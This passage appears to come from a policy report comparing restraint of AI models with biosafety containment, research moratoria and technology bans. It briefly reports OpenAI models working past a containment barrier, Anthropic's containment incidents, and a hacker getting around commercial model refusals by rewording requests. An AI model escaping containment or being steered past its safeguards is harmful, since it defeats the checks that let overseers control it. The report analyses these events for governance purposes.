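Open-weight models matter more here than rivals' closed models. The developer of a closed model can filter requests and ban users, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the general lag with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between a publicly available proprietary model first reaching the same score and the release of the open-weight model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and by 3 December its score was 93 days behind the frontier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The lag has stayed in roughly this range for some time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and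 DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025.

Other measures differ materially. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at roughly 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. However, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported an index on which Kimi had already scored above Fable 5.1 in October. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December, AISI found that the gap had broadly held since then.

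Raschka's count starts when a proprietary model becomes public, so it doesn't include the time a developer spends withholding one. Defenders who have access to the withheld model can use that time. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the public frontier at release, but by then the first Glasswing partners had been working with Mythos-level hacking capabilities for almost seven months.

The value of those months is debatable. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that keeping dangerous models from criminals was "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should improve cybersecurity instead. He described a fairly unskilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using two older commercial models. In more than 1,000 sessions, one model flagged a single violation and the other flagged nine, and the hacker could continue by rewording the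 requests. But Uren accepted that open-weight models could not yet run a fully automated campaign. Calling the debate moot was therefore premature in June, when there were still two to five months left to prepare.

Finding a flaw during the delay protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws the model found. A half-year delay does more good if maintainers can clear the backlog in that time, and there is little public evidence that they can.

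### Restraint that leaves no record

These cases are a biased sample because they include only restraint that somebody announced. If a company trains a model, decides it is too risky and says nothing, it will not appear in any table. GPT-2 gives some idea of what is missing. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, none of which had yet made a full-size version public. A few organisations with similar models, such as Hugging Face, explained why they were holding back. OpenAI didn't name the groups it had spoken with, and said such conversations are difficult because they involve talking candidly about proprietary systems.

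Anthropic and OpenAI also withheld the cryptographic findings for some time, possibly months. They issued their statement three days after a US government announcement referred to the discoveries.

Counting only announced restrictions probably makes restraint look shorter than it is. Companies tend to announce a restriction when they are introducing something they hope to sell, which gives them a strong commercial reason to end it. Models that developers shelve for good are never launched, so those restrictions are less likely to be announced. Averaging only the restrictions that have ended would also make restraint look shorter, because it would exclude the hacking ability of Mythos 5, which Anthropic may go on restricting for years. Companies may also have quietly dropped restrictions they never announced, which would make restraint look longer than it is, but nobody outside the companies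 can say how often that happens.

### The charge that withholding is marketing

Some critics suspect that developers call a model "too dangerous to release" mainly for publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared Anthropic's announcement with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and found "elements of a publicity stunt" in both, though it allowed that the caution might be justified. It argued that a company whose model is ahead of its competitors' loses little by generating publicity while it prepares the commercial version.

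Willison agreed that such claims are a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was warranted this time. He traced the OpenBSD fix through the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers with nothing to sell, including Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, who said that AI-written security reports used to be obviously wrong or low in quality, but that good, real ones had begun to arrive about a month earlier. AISI's tests later supported this view, since Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. The fears about GPT-2 never had this kind of evidence, and OpenAI looked for the feared misuse and mostly did not find it.

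A true warning can still be good publicity, so this doesn't settle Anthropic's motives. Pricing is weak evidence that the company wasn't selling exclusivity. It could have charged more for Mythos 5, the restricted model, but at launch Mythos 5 cost the same as Fable 5 and less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Still, Anthropic gives up very little by keeping the restriction that has lasted. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the classifiers, and in those sessions customers got essentially the full performance of Mythos 5.

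## High-containment biology laboratories

AI developers can lift the restrictions they place on their own models whenever they choose. Laboratories that study Ebola or smallpox have much less freedom to relax theirs, and they have continued to isolate these pathogens for decades even though some have escaped. These laboratories are probably the best evidence that isolating AI could last, as long as the reasons isolation lasted for pathogens would also apply to AI.

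### The four biosafety levels

Microbiologists used to catch diseases from their work fairly often. A 1949 survey sent to about 5,000 laboratories found 1,342 infections and 39 deaths (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026, *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*). Over the next few decades, specialists developed safety cabinets, protective equipment and eventually a scale of four biosafety levels, each adding precautions to the one below it.

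| Level | Typical work | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that don't usually make healthy adults ill | Ordinary good laboratory practice |
| 2 | Microbes that cause disease, but rarely a serious one that doctors can't treat | Trained staff, limited access, safety cabinets for anything that might splash or get into the air |
| 3 | Microbes that can kill, often through the air, such as tuberculosis | Separation from other laboratories, two sets of doors, inward airflow, filtered exhaust air |
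| 4 | Deadly microbes that usually have no vaccine or treatment, such as Ebola | Complete separation of the worker from the microbe |

The containment level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe. Growing a virus in large quantities may require more containment than testing a blood sample for it.

A level-4 laboratory is generally a separate building or a completely isolated zone with its own ventilation, according to Florida State University. Fans keep the air pressure lower inside than outside, so air flows in through any leak, and filters clean the air on its way out. Staff sterilise liquid waste before it reaches the sewer. Workers either handle the microbe through gloves built into sealed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) found that 41 of the 49 laboratories with available data used suits,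 seven used cabinets and one used both.

Entering and leaving a suit laboratory is slow. A worker changes out of street clothes, puts on the suit and connects it to an air hose. On the way out, the worker stands under a chemical shower that disinfects the suit, takes it off and then washes. *Framework for Leadership and Training of Biosafety Level 4 Laboratory Workers* (2008) recommends that new staff receive instruction in theory, hands-on practice and a period of work under a mentor. For a long time the field was a small group of scientists who knew each other. Laboratory directors trained people personally and did research in their own facilities, so an accident could have killed them.

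### What the law requires in the United States

The biosafety levels are mostly guidance. The standard American manual is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. According to its foreword, it is an advisory document and is "not intended to be a regulatory document".

Binding law applies to particular pathogens. The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, controls who may possess, use or transfer the pathogens and toxins on an official list, which includes anthrax, Ebola and smallpox. The list does not include the virus that causes Covid-19 (Federal Select Agent Program, *FAQ*), so a laboratory can work with that virus without registering.

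To register, an organisation tells the program which agents it wants, who will handle them, and what work those people will do in each room. Inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate, which the organisation must typically renew every three years. The FBI checks the records of everyone who will have access. At the end of 2024, 230 organisations were registered and 8,902 people had approval for access. The FBI's checks ruled out 18 applicants that year.

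The federal rule in eCFR's *§ 73.12 Biosafety* requires a registered laboratory to have a written biosafety plan, review it every year and test it with a drill at least once a year. The laboratory's containment must also be "sufficient to contain" the agent. Because the rule provides only that laboratories "should consider" the CDC manual when they write the plan, a laboratory may depart from the manual if it can satisfy the inspectors that its own arrangements work.

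Inspectors may come unannounced, and they carried out 196 inspections in 2024. A laboratory that falls short has 30 days to fix the problem unless it agrees to a longer corrective plan, and the program can suspend or revoke its registration if it doesn't fix it. Laboratories need permission to transfer an agent and must immediately report any theft, loss or release. Civil fines run up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation. Someone who knowingly possesses a select agent without registering faces up to five years in prison, and people barred by law from access, such as those with serious criminal convictions, face up to ten.

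The program rarely uses its heaviest penalties. In 2024 it did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one organisation for possible fines and notified the FBI of 14 matters, most of them losses that resulted from poor record keeping. The program takes its small number of compliance problems as a sign that most laboratories follow the rules. That may well be right, although lenient inspections would produce similar figures.

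Most other countries have less oversight than this. No binding international system oversees the laboratories. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 32 of the 34 African countries with a level-3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation or mandatory training requirements.

### How many level-4 laboratories there are

King's College London counted 69 level-4 laboratories in 27 countries at the beginning of 2023, of which 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned. Two years earlier, the same project had counted 59 in 23 countries, also including those under construction or planned. About three-quarters are in or planned for urban areas. Most are small, and roughly half take up less floor space than a tennis court.

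Other counts differ. Garbuglia and colleagues cite one of 110 laboratories in 34 countries and another, from the World Health Organization (WHO), of only 43. Some of the gap is probably because countries define maximum containment differently. But there is also no complete international register, and even within the United States, the official figure for 2008 was five, while researchers counted 11 or 12, including some still under construction. If outsiders can't agree on how many of these large, expensive, specialised buildings exist, they can hardly know how well each one is run.

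### The record of escapes

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory. She fell ill in August 1978 and died a month later, the last person known to have died of smallpox. Her mother caught the disease and recovered. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, killed himself while Parker was in hospital.

An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct, but a court acquitted the university of breaking safety law, and the route is still disputed. The inquiry also found, on firmer ground, that the laboratory's facilities fell well short of the WHO's standards, that some staff had no special training, and that British inspectors had allowed the work to continue anyway. Bedson had also told the WHO that his smallpox work was declining when he was rushing to finish it before the laboratory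 closed. Poor equipment, human error and concealment all played a part, but nobody knows which of them led to Parker's death.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet weapons programme who later moved to the United States, said that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter and nobody had replaced it. The authorities blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role. Outside scientists then showed that the victims had been clustered in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

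The missing filter was an ordinary accident, but the government lied about it for thirteen years because the facility was for biological weapons, which the Biological Weapons Convention had banned. Reporting rules are of little use when the government that would enforce them is hiding the work.

**SARS, 2003–2004.** After the SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, the virus infected six laboratory workers: one in Singapore, one in Taiwan and four at a single institute in Beijing. (Garbuglia and colleagues date all six infections to 2003, but those in Beijing came in early 2004.) The Singapore patient was a student working on West Nile virus who didn't know that the sample also contained SARS virus. Investigators found poor training, poor records and faulty equipment. In Taiwan, a researcher became infected while hastily cleaning up a spill in a level-4 laboratory, the highest level of containment.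 In Beijing, researchers worked in an ordinary laboratory with virus they believed they had killed. The resulting outbreak infected nine people, including one researcher's mother, who died.

Foot-and-mouth disease broke out on farms near Pirbright in southern England in August 2007. The strain, first isolated in 1967, no longer circulated anywhere, but laboratories used it to make vaccines. That led investigators to a site shared by a government-funded institute and a vaccine company, where virus had leaked from a damaged wastewater pipe. The parties responsible had known for years that the drains needed work but had not agreed on who should pay. The government department that licensed the site was also one of the institute's main customers.

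American laboratories reported 639 releases of select agents between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013). Eleven of the reports involved an infection, but nobody died or passed the disease on. In 2024 they reported 273 releases, none of which caused illness.

A "release" is usually less serious than the word suggests, because the term covers a needlestick or a spill outside a safety cabinet. Unregistered laboratories submitted 190 of the 273 reports. Many of these are hospital or diagnostic laboratories whose staff open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and only later find out what was in it. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, 876 worked in such laboratories, so most of the known exposures happened where nobody had thought containment was necessary.

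The official figures leave out incidents that nobody noticed. In 2014 a CDC laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a dangerous one and shipped it to another laboratory, which discovered the mistake.

Together, the cases suggest that people cause more escapes than equipment does. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study of 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal, which found that procedural errors accounted for 69.3%. The share is uncertain because many countries don't require laboratories to report accidents, and an error that one person can keep quiet about is especially likely to go unreported.

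### Smallpox and the two approved sites

After the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, the only known virus left was in laboratory freezers. In the mid-1970s more than 70 laboratories had held it. The WHO asked them to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and Parker's death made it harder to refuse. By 1984 only two approved sites remained, the CDC in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. The Moscow collection later moved to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia.

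The smallpox arrangement is the strictest isolation anyone has achieved for a pathogen. Ordinary biosafety rules govern how a laboratory handles a virus, but this arrangement also determines which laboratories may have it. A WHO committee reviews proposed research, WHO teams inspect the two laboratories allowed to keep the virus, and no other laboratory is supposed to hold more than 20% of its genome. The WHO can't punish anyone for breaking these rules, but governments can under national law. In the United States, unauthorised possession of the virus carries a prison sentence of at least 25 years.

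Smallpox was easier to confine to two buildings because it no longer existed in nature, and few laboratories had much reason to keep it once nobody was catching it. No agreement could confine Ebola in the same way, because it keeps returning from wild animals.

Even so, the arrangement has had serious failures. The two-site limit covers only declared stocks, and in 2014 workers found vials of smallpox that had sat forgotten for decades in a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. More seriously, Alibek reported that the Soviet Union was producing smallpox for weapons in the 1980s while it was one of the two official custodians. The remaining stocks were also supposed to be temporary, but the WHO's member states have repeatedly put off destroying them since 1993, largely because the United States and Russia want to continue research on vaccines and treatments.

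### Why laboratories stayed isolated

Scientists kept containing pathogens after all of these escapes, and a leaking pipe would have been a strange reason to stop. After the Birmingham escape, governments and the WHO concentrated smallpox in fewer places, much as OpenAI and Anthropic tightened isolation after their own incidents.

The main reason is probably that the work is still useful under containment. Scientists can infect cells, test drugs and develop vaccines inside a level-4 laboratory, then publish the results and send out the vaccine while the virus stays inside. People outside can benefit from the research without the live virus, so there is little reason to let the virus out.

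Harm from an escape is also fairly easy to recognise. Smallpox in a British city in 1978 could only have come from a laboratory, and the Pirbright strain was almost as clear a sign of its source. Sverdlovsk is the exception, and it took a powerful government to hide what happened there. Laboratory staff are often the first victims, which gives them a personal reason to take care.

Licensing works partly because the facilities and the pathogens are scarce. Only eight organisations in the American program had approval for level-4 work in 2024. A scientist who wants to study Ebola needs access to one of their laboratories, a security check and a sample, whose transfer the program must approve. The authorities can stop the research at any of these steps. A scientist who evaded these controls would risk prison, and no reputable journal would publish the research.

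Compliance does burden organisations. One registration application that the program approved in 2024 had been pending since 2019. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations withdrew from the program, and the three that did so in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Organisations that find the rules too burdensome can stop working with listed pathogens, which may have relieved some of the pressure to weaken the rules.

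Liability seems to have mattered less. The University of Birmingham was acquitted, and Sverdlovsk's victims had no realistic way to sue the Soviet army. The threat of losing a licence probably does more to keep a laboratory careful than the threat of a lawsuit, because an inspector can act before anyone gets hurt.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Laboratory barriers have to withstand wear, accidents and carelessness, and engineers can estimate how often each will happen. No pathogen can deliberately search for a way out, but OpenAI's models worked their way past a barrier in July 2026. A capable model making thousands of attempts might find in an afternoon a weakness that would go unnoticed for years in a laboratory. A laboratory's safety record is therefore weak evidence of how well a similar barrier would hold an AI.

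The comparison with high-containment laboratories is more informative about Anthropic's four incidents, which began with a human mistake about whether the tests were offline. Biosafety inspectors would recognize this kind of mistake. Their usual remedies, such as checking the containment before work starts and reporting every breach to someone outside the organization, would suit AI developers quite well. Anthropic has since started checking containment before its cybersecurity tests.

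A virus is also much harder to copy than an open-weight model, because copying it takes a sample and the means to keep it alive rather than just a download. That difference has narrowed, though. The smallpox genome has been public since the 1990s, and in 2018 Canadian researchers described rebuilding horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered from a company for about $100,000. Even for expert virologists with a good laboratory, this was far harder than downloading a file, but it means that guarding the two official stocks of smallpox no longer guarantees control of the virus. For AI, an arrangement like the one for smallpox could at most cover models whose weights have never been published.

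The commercial pressure to loosen containment is much weaker for pathogens than for AI. Of the 66 level-4 laboratories whose owners King's College London could identify, two were private. None of the eight American organisations approved for level-4 work was a commercial company. Nobody profits from letting Ebola out of a laboratory, but customers pay for AI agents that can act on their email, files and accounts. No industry has ever stood to earn billions from the removal of the rules on pathogens. At Pirbright, which had a commercial vaccine maker on site, a disagreement about a repair bill was enough to leave a leaking drain in place.

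For these reasons the laboratories are a much better analogy for training and testing AI than for selling it. A developer can train a model in isolation and release it afterwards, which is roughly what a laboratory does with a vaccine. The analogy is imperfect even here, because a model, unlike a vaccine, may not be safe to release.

The laboratories offer even less support for capability caps and pauses, because containment has never limited how much dangerous work people do. Before 1990 the United States had two level-4 laboratories. Three more opened in the following decade, and after the attacks of September 2001 another ten were built, under construction or planned by 2008, according to *Oversight Without Obstruction* (2008). Since the Covid-19 pandemic began, nine countries have announced plans for 12 more, and King's College London found no sign that oversight was growing stronger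 to match. Containment may have encouraged this growth by making the work acceptable to the public and to the cities where most of the laboratories stand. Isolating AI training could likewise encourage more of it, so stricter isolation may not help people who want to slow development.

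## Research moratoria in the life sciences

Containment rules govern how scientists handle a dangerous microbe, but not whether they may create one. Several times since 1974, biologists or the governments that fund them have gone further and tried to stop a whole line of research.

| Research | Who called for the pause | What it covered | Duration | What ended it | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
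| Recombinant DNA | A committee of American scientists, July 1974 | Two types of experiment | 7 months | Safety rules agreed at Asilomar | None |
| Bird flu | Flu researchers, January 2012 | Making the virus spread between mammals | 12 months | The researchers' own decision | None |
| Gain-of-function | US government, October 2014 | New federal funding for work on three kinds of virus | 38 months | Case-by-case review | One disputed grant |
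| Gain-of-function | US president, May 2025 | Federal funding for work on many more pathogens | 19 months so far | – | Signs that some funding continued |
| Heritable gene editing | An international summit, December 2015 | Pregnancies from edited embryos | 11 years so far | – | He Jiankui, 2018 |
| Mirror bacteria | 38 scientists, December 2024 | Creating them at all | 2 years so far | – | None |

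### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often so that bacteria will copy it. In the early 1970s they usually used *E. coli*. Some strains of it live in the human gut, so biologists worried that a harmful new gene might spread from the laboratory to people.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The paper conceded that the danger was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that scientists might have to forgo some worthwhile experiments. It also proposed a way to end the pause. It asked the National Institutes of Health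 (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider drawing up guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year.

Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this can only mean that no violation was discovered. The Soviet Union was starting a secret programme to use the new genetics in weapons, and outsiders could not know what its laboratories were doing.

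About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments with higher estimated risk, and to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. NIH turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines applied only to scientists with federal funding. Congress considered several bills to extend them to everyone but passed none.

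The one well-known violation came after the pause, in 1977, when a San Francisco team trying to copy the rat insulin gene used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The scientists destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

NIH started relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only minimal precautions. Companies wanted to use the technique, but new evidence also supported relaxing the rules. Researchers had put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*, exposed mice to the bacteria and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. The guidelines have still outlasted the pause by half a century. In August 2026 NIH proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards while removing "red tape for low-risk research" (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

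### Gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries people alters a pathogen so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease. Scientists do it to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. In 2011 two groups announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu pass between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Flu researchers then agreed to stop such work for 60 days. According to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*, they kept the halt going for a year, until about the time the US government issued new rules.

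The next pause began in October 2014, when the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It followed a series of accidents in federal laboratories. The government could only encourage researchers with existing grants or other funding to pause voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service (2022) put the number of projects initially affected at 18. The head of NIH counted 21 and said that 10 of them later received exceptions, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*.

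The government expected to finish in less than a year but took more than three. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause and began sending proposals of this kind to a review panel in its parent department. The panel has reviewed only four projects, according to ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*. It approved, with changes, two that the pause had interrupted, and rejected the riskiest parts of the other two. The panel was therefore willing to refuse research, but four cases in more than seven years suggest that very little research met the definition or that funding officials seldom referred research that did.

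Whether anyone broke the 2014 pause depends on how you read its wording. In 2016 NIH staff flagged a proposal by the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses, and an NIH committee decided that the pause didn't apply. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* presents this as a failure of oversight. The group campaigns on the issue, but the oversight did have a weakness, since the agency that wanted to fund the research also decided whether the pause covered it.

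In May 2025 President Trump ordered a broader suspension, one day before a stricter policy from the previous administration was due to take effect. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) allowed 120 days for a replacement, but the replacement took 441 days. In the meantime, Reason (2025) reported indications that NIH was still funding risky virology.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), turned part of the pause into a permanent funding ban. It prohibits federal support for research likely to produce any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, if the consequences for society could be serious. The ban covers any disease-causing agent rather than only those on a fixed list. An independent body will review borderline projects, and violators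 can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

Projects that NIH had already suspended stay suspended until it issues detailed instructions, which were due in mid-November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes, still showed no such instructions late that month. About half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, according to the Chinese-language 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks agencies could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively.

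### Heritable human gene editing

A child born from a gene-edited embryo can pass the change on to later generations. The tool CRISPR made such editing practical in the early 2010s. In December 2015 a summit organised by American, British and Chinese scientific academies concluded that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo would be "irresponsible" until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. The summit still supported continued laboratory research. Its chairman, David Baltimore, had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA.

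This time the funder had little power because US law already barred federal money for research that destroys human embryos, so there were few grants to withhold. Congress instead barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to test edited embryos in pregnancy, which makes a legal trial impossible in the United States.

He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third child from the project was born in 2019. He had tried to make the children resistant to HIV, although fertility clinics already had safe ways to keep a father's infection from reaching his child. Several American scientists had known of his plans and some had objected privately, but none warned the public, and a reporter exposed the project.

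Chinese guidelines already prohibited what He had done but carried no criminal penalties. A court instead convicted him of illegal medical practice, fined him three million yuan and sentenced him to three years in prison, which he served, as the Center for Genetics and Society's *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos* recounts. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a specific crime in China, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

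No one is publicly known to have repeated the experiment, but some companies would like to offer the procedure. Undark (2026) named three startups with ambitions in embryo editing: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics shut down in March 2026. A reporter who investigated Preventive told KQED that the company has looked at doing its research abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, where embryo editing is legal. Scientists at Columbia University who recently edited human embryos in the laboratory still consider clinical use premature, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. In 2025 several professional societies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, so the field's leaders still appear to support restrictions.

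### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things consistently use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems, viruses and predators recognise molecules partly by their shape, so a mirror bacterium might escape all of them and spread through people, animals and plants.

Nobody can build a mirror cell yet, and in December 2024 a paper in *Science* by 38 scientists said that doing so was probably at least a decade away. The scientists argued that mirror cells should not be built unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and they asked funders not to support the work. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell but gave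 it up.

The American funding ban of July 2026 covers the creation of mirror organisms. By September no government had passed a law against creating them, and some scientists thought a ban was premature. The call for restraint has already changed what some scientists work on and what the US government will fund. Both changes were easier because no company was selling mirror bacteria and few careers depended on them. The absence of a mirror bacterium after two years is not evidence that restraint works, since nobody could have made one in that time.

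### Why most researchers complied

In 1974 the people who could do the restricted experiments mostly knew each other, and two signers of the moratorium letter, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the technique. A scientist who ignored the letter would have had trouble publishing the results and offended the people who reviewed grant applications. But peer pressure depends on someone speaking up, and the people who knew about He Jiankui's work kept quiet. Frontier AI is also a small field, but its leading companies compete for customers and can profit from work they never publish.

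Funders are a stronger check because they can act without waiting for a complaint. A virologist usually can't do much without a grant, and NIH can attach conditions to one. Grant conditions now also affect suppliers. From July 2027, scientists with federal grants must buy synthetic DNA from companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences. No public agency has similar power over the largest AI developers, which raise their money from investors and customers. Control over advanced chips is a closer equivalent, because developers need chips regardless of who funds them.

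Researchers were also more willing to stop when they could see how they would be allowed to restart. The 1974 letter led to guidelines, and the 2014 pause led to a review panel. Both pauses were useful mainly because they gave people time to write rules. An AI pause would lack this advantage if it ended on a fixed date with no rules ready, or if its end depended on a condition nobody could judge.

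These arrangements are all weaker for private and foreign work. In 2022, for example, Boston University researchers combined parts of two strains of the Covid-19 virus without seeking federal review. The university said it had not needed to ask because it had paid for the experiments itself. Trump's 2025 order called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days, along with a proposal for any legislation it required. The 2026 policy requires institutions with federal grants to report such research, but acknowledges that stopping all of it would take a new law. DNA screening has the same gap, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to close it.

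American funders can withhold money from laboratories abroad but can't stop those that don't need it. *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik 2026) describes oversight of this kind of research as "overwhelmingly national and fragmented". China's prosecution of He shows that national law can be effective within a country's borders, but a company might avoid it by working elsewhere, as Preventive's interest in the Emirates illustrates.

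### Were the pauses just short and cheap?

Only the recombinant DNA moratorium was short enough to support a sceptic's objection that scientists accepted these restrictions only because they gave up so little. Paul Duprex, a virologist who opposed the 2014 pause, said in WGBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) that the consultation was at least "not open-ended". Three years later, he said colleagues' work had been in limbo (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*). The pause overran its schedule by more than two years, but there was no open revolt. The restraint on pregnancies from edited embryos has lasted 11 years, and only one person is known to have violated it.

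The point about how much people give up under a moratorium is harder to answer. The 2014 pause affected about 20 projects. Roughly half got exceptions, and scientists in at least two of the others kept their grants and used the money for safer research. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one, so few of them need embryo editing. The current American suspension is broader and has drawn louder objections. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported the American Society for Microbiology's view that shutting down this research will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks.

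Recombinant DNA is a partial exception, because its value was already becoming clear. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford University applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's technique. The patent eventually earned about $250 million. People with a good deal to gain had agreed to wait, but they were giving up only two types of experiment for a few months, and they could still file patents and continue other work. In 1976, after the pause was over, Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company to use the technique.

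None of these pauses required an established industry to stop developing its main product. A general pause on frontier AI, such as the one requested in the 2023 open letter, would require this, so the biologists' compliance is weak evidence that AI companies would agree to one. The precedents are more encouraging for narrow restrictions on things no company sells yet, because a developer has much less to lose by giving up a dangerous line of research before customers, investors and staff depend on it.

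## Treaties and bans on weapons, ozone-depleting chemicals and supersonic flight

Researchers looking for precedents for AI have collected cases of people holding back a technology in many fields besides biology, including weapons, energy and medicine.

### Two surveys of restraint

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, listed more than a dozen cases of delayed or abandoned technologies in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Some were only delayed. English investors, for example, avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Governments considered and dropped others, such as radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop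 "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. In a longer list, Maas rated candidate cases for the strength of the restraint and its relevance to advanced AI, though he called the ratings subjective.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, used a narrower definition. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, it looked for cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, and planned to answer a fixed set of questions about the promising ones. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases and estimates the value of what people gave up: $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), $1–10 billion a year for nuclear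 power in the countries that restricted it, and $1–10 trillion for Covid-19 vaccine trials that would have deliberately infected volunteers.

These sums exaggerate the temptation, because nobody could have captured most of the value as profit. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but the company that made it would not necessarily have sold more doses. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this as the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. It also says the value of AI will probably be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

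Both surveys have a selection problem. Maas thinks the record probably undercounts restraint because people forget weapons that were designed but never built. He adds that when a government drops a project because of its risks, people may later assume that it would never have worked. A survey can just as easily overcount restraint by including technologies that failed for other reasons, such as cost. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to drivers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, which seems a weak explanation beside the poor batteries of the time. AI Impacts also chose cases because they looked like examples of restraint, so it was unlikely to find many cases where restraint failed.

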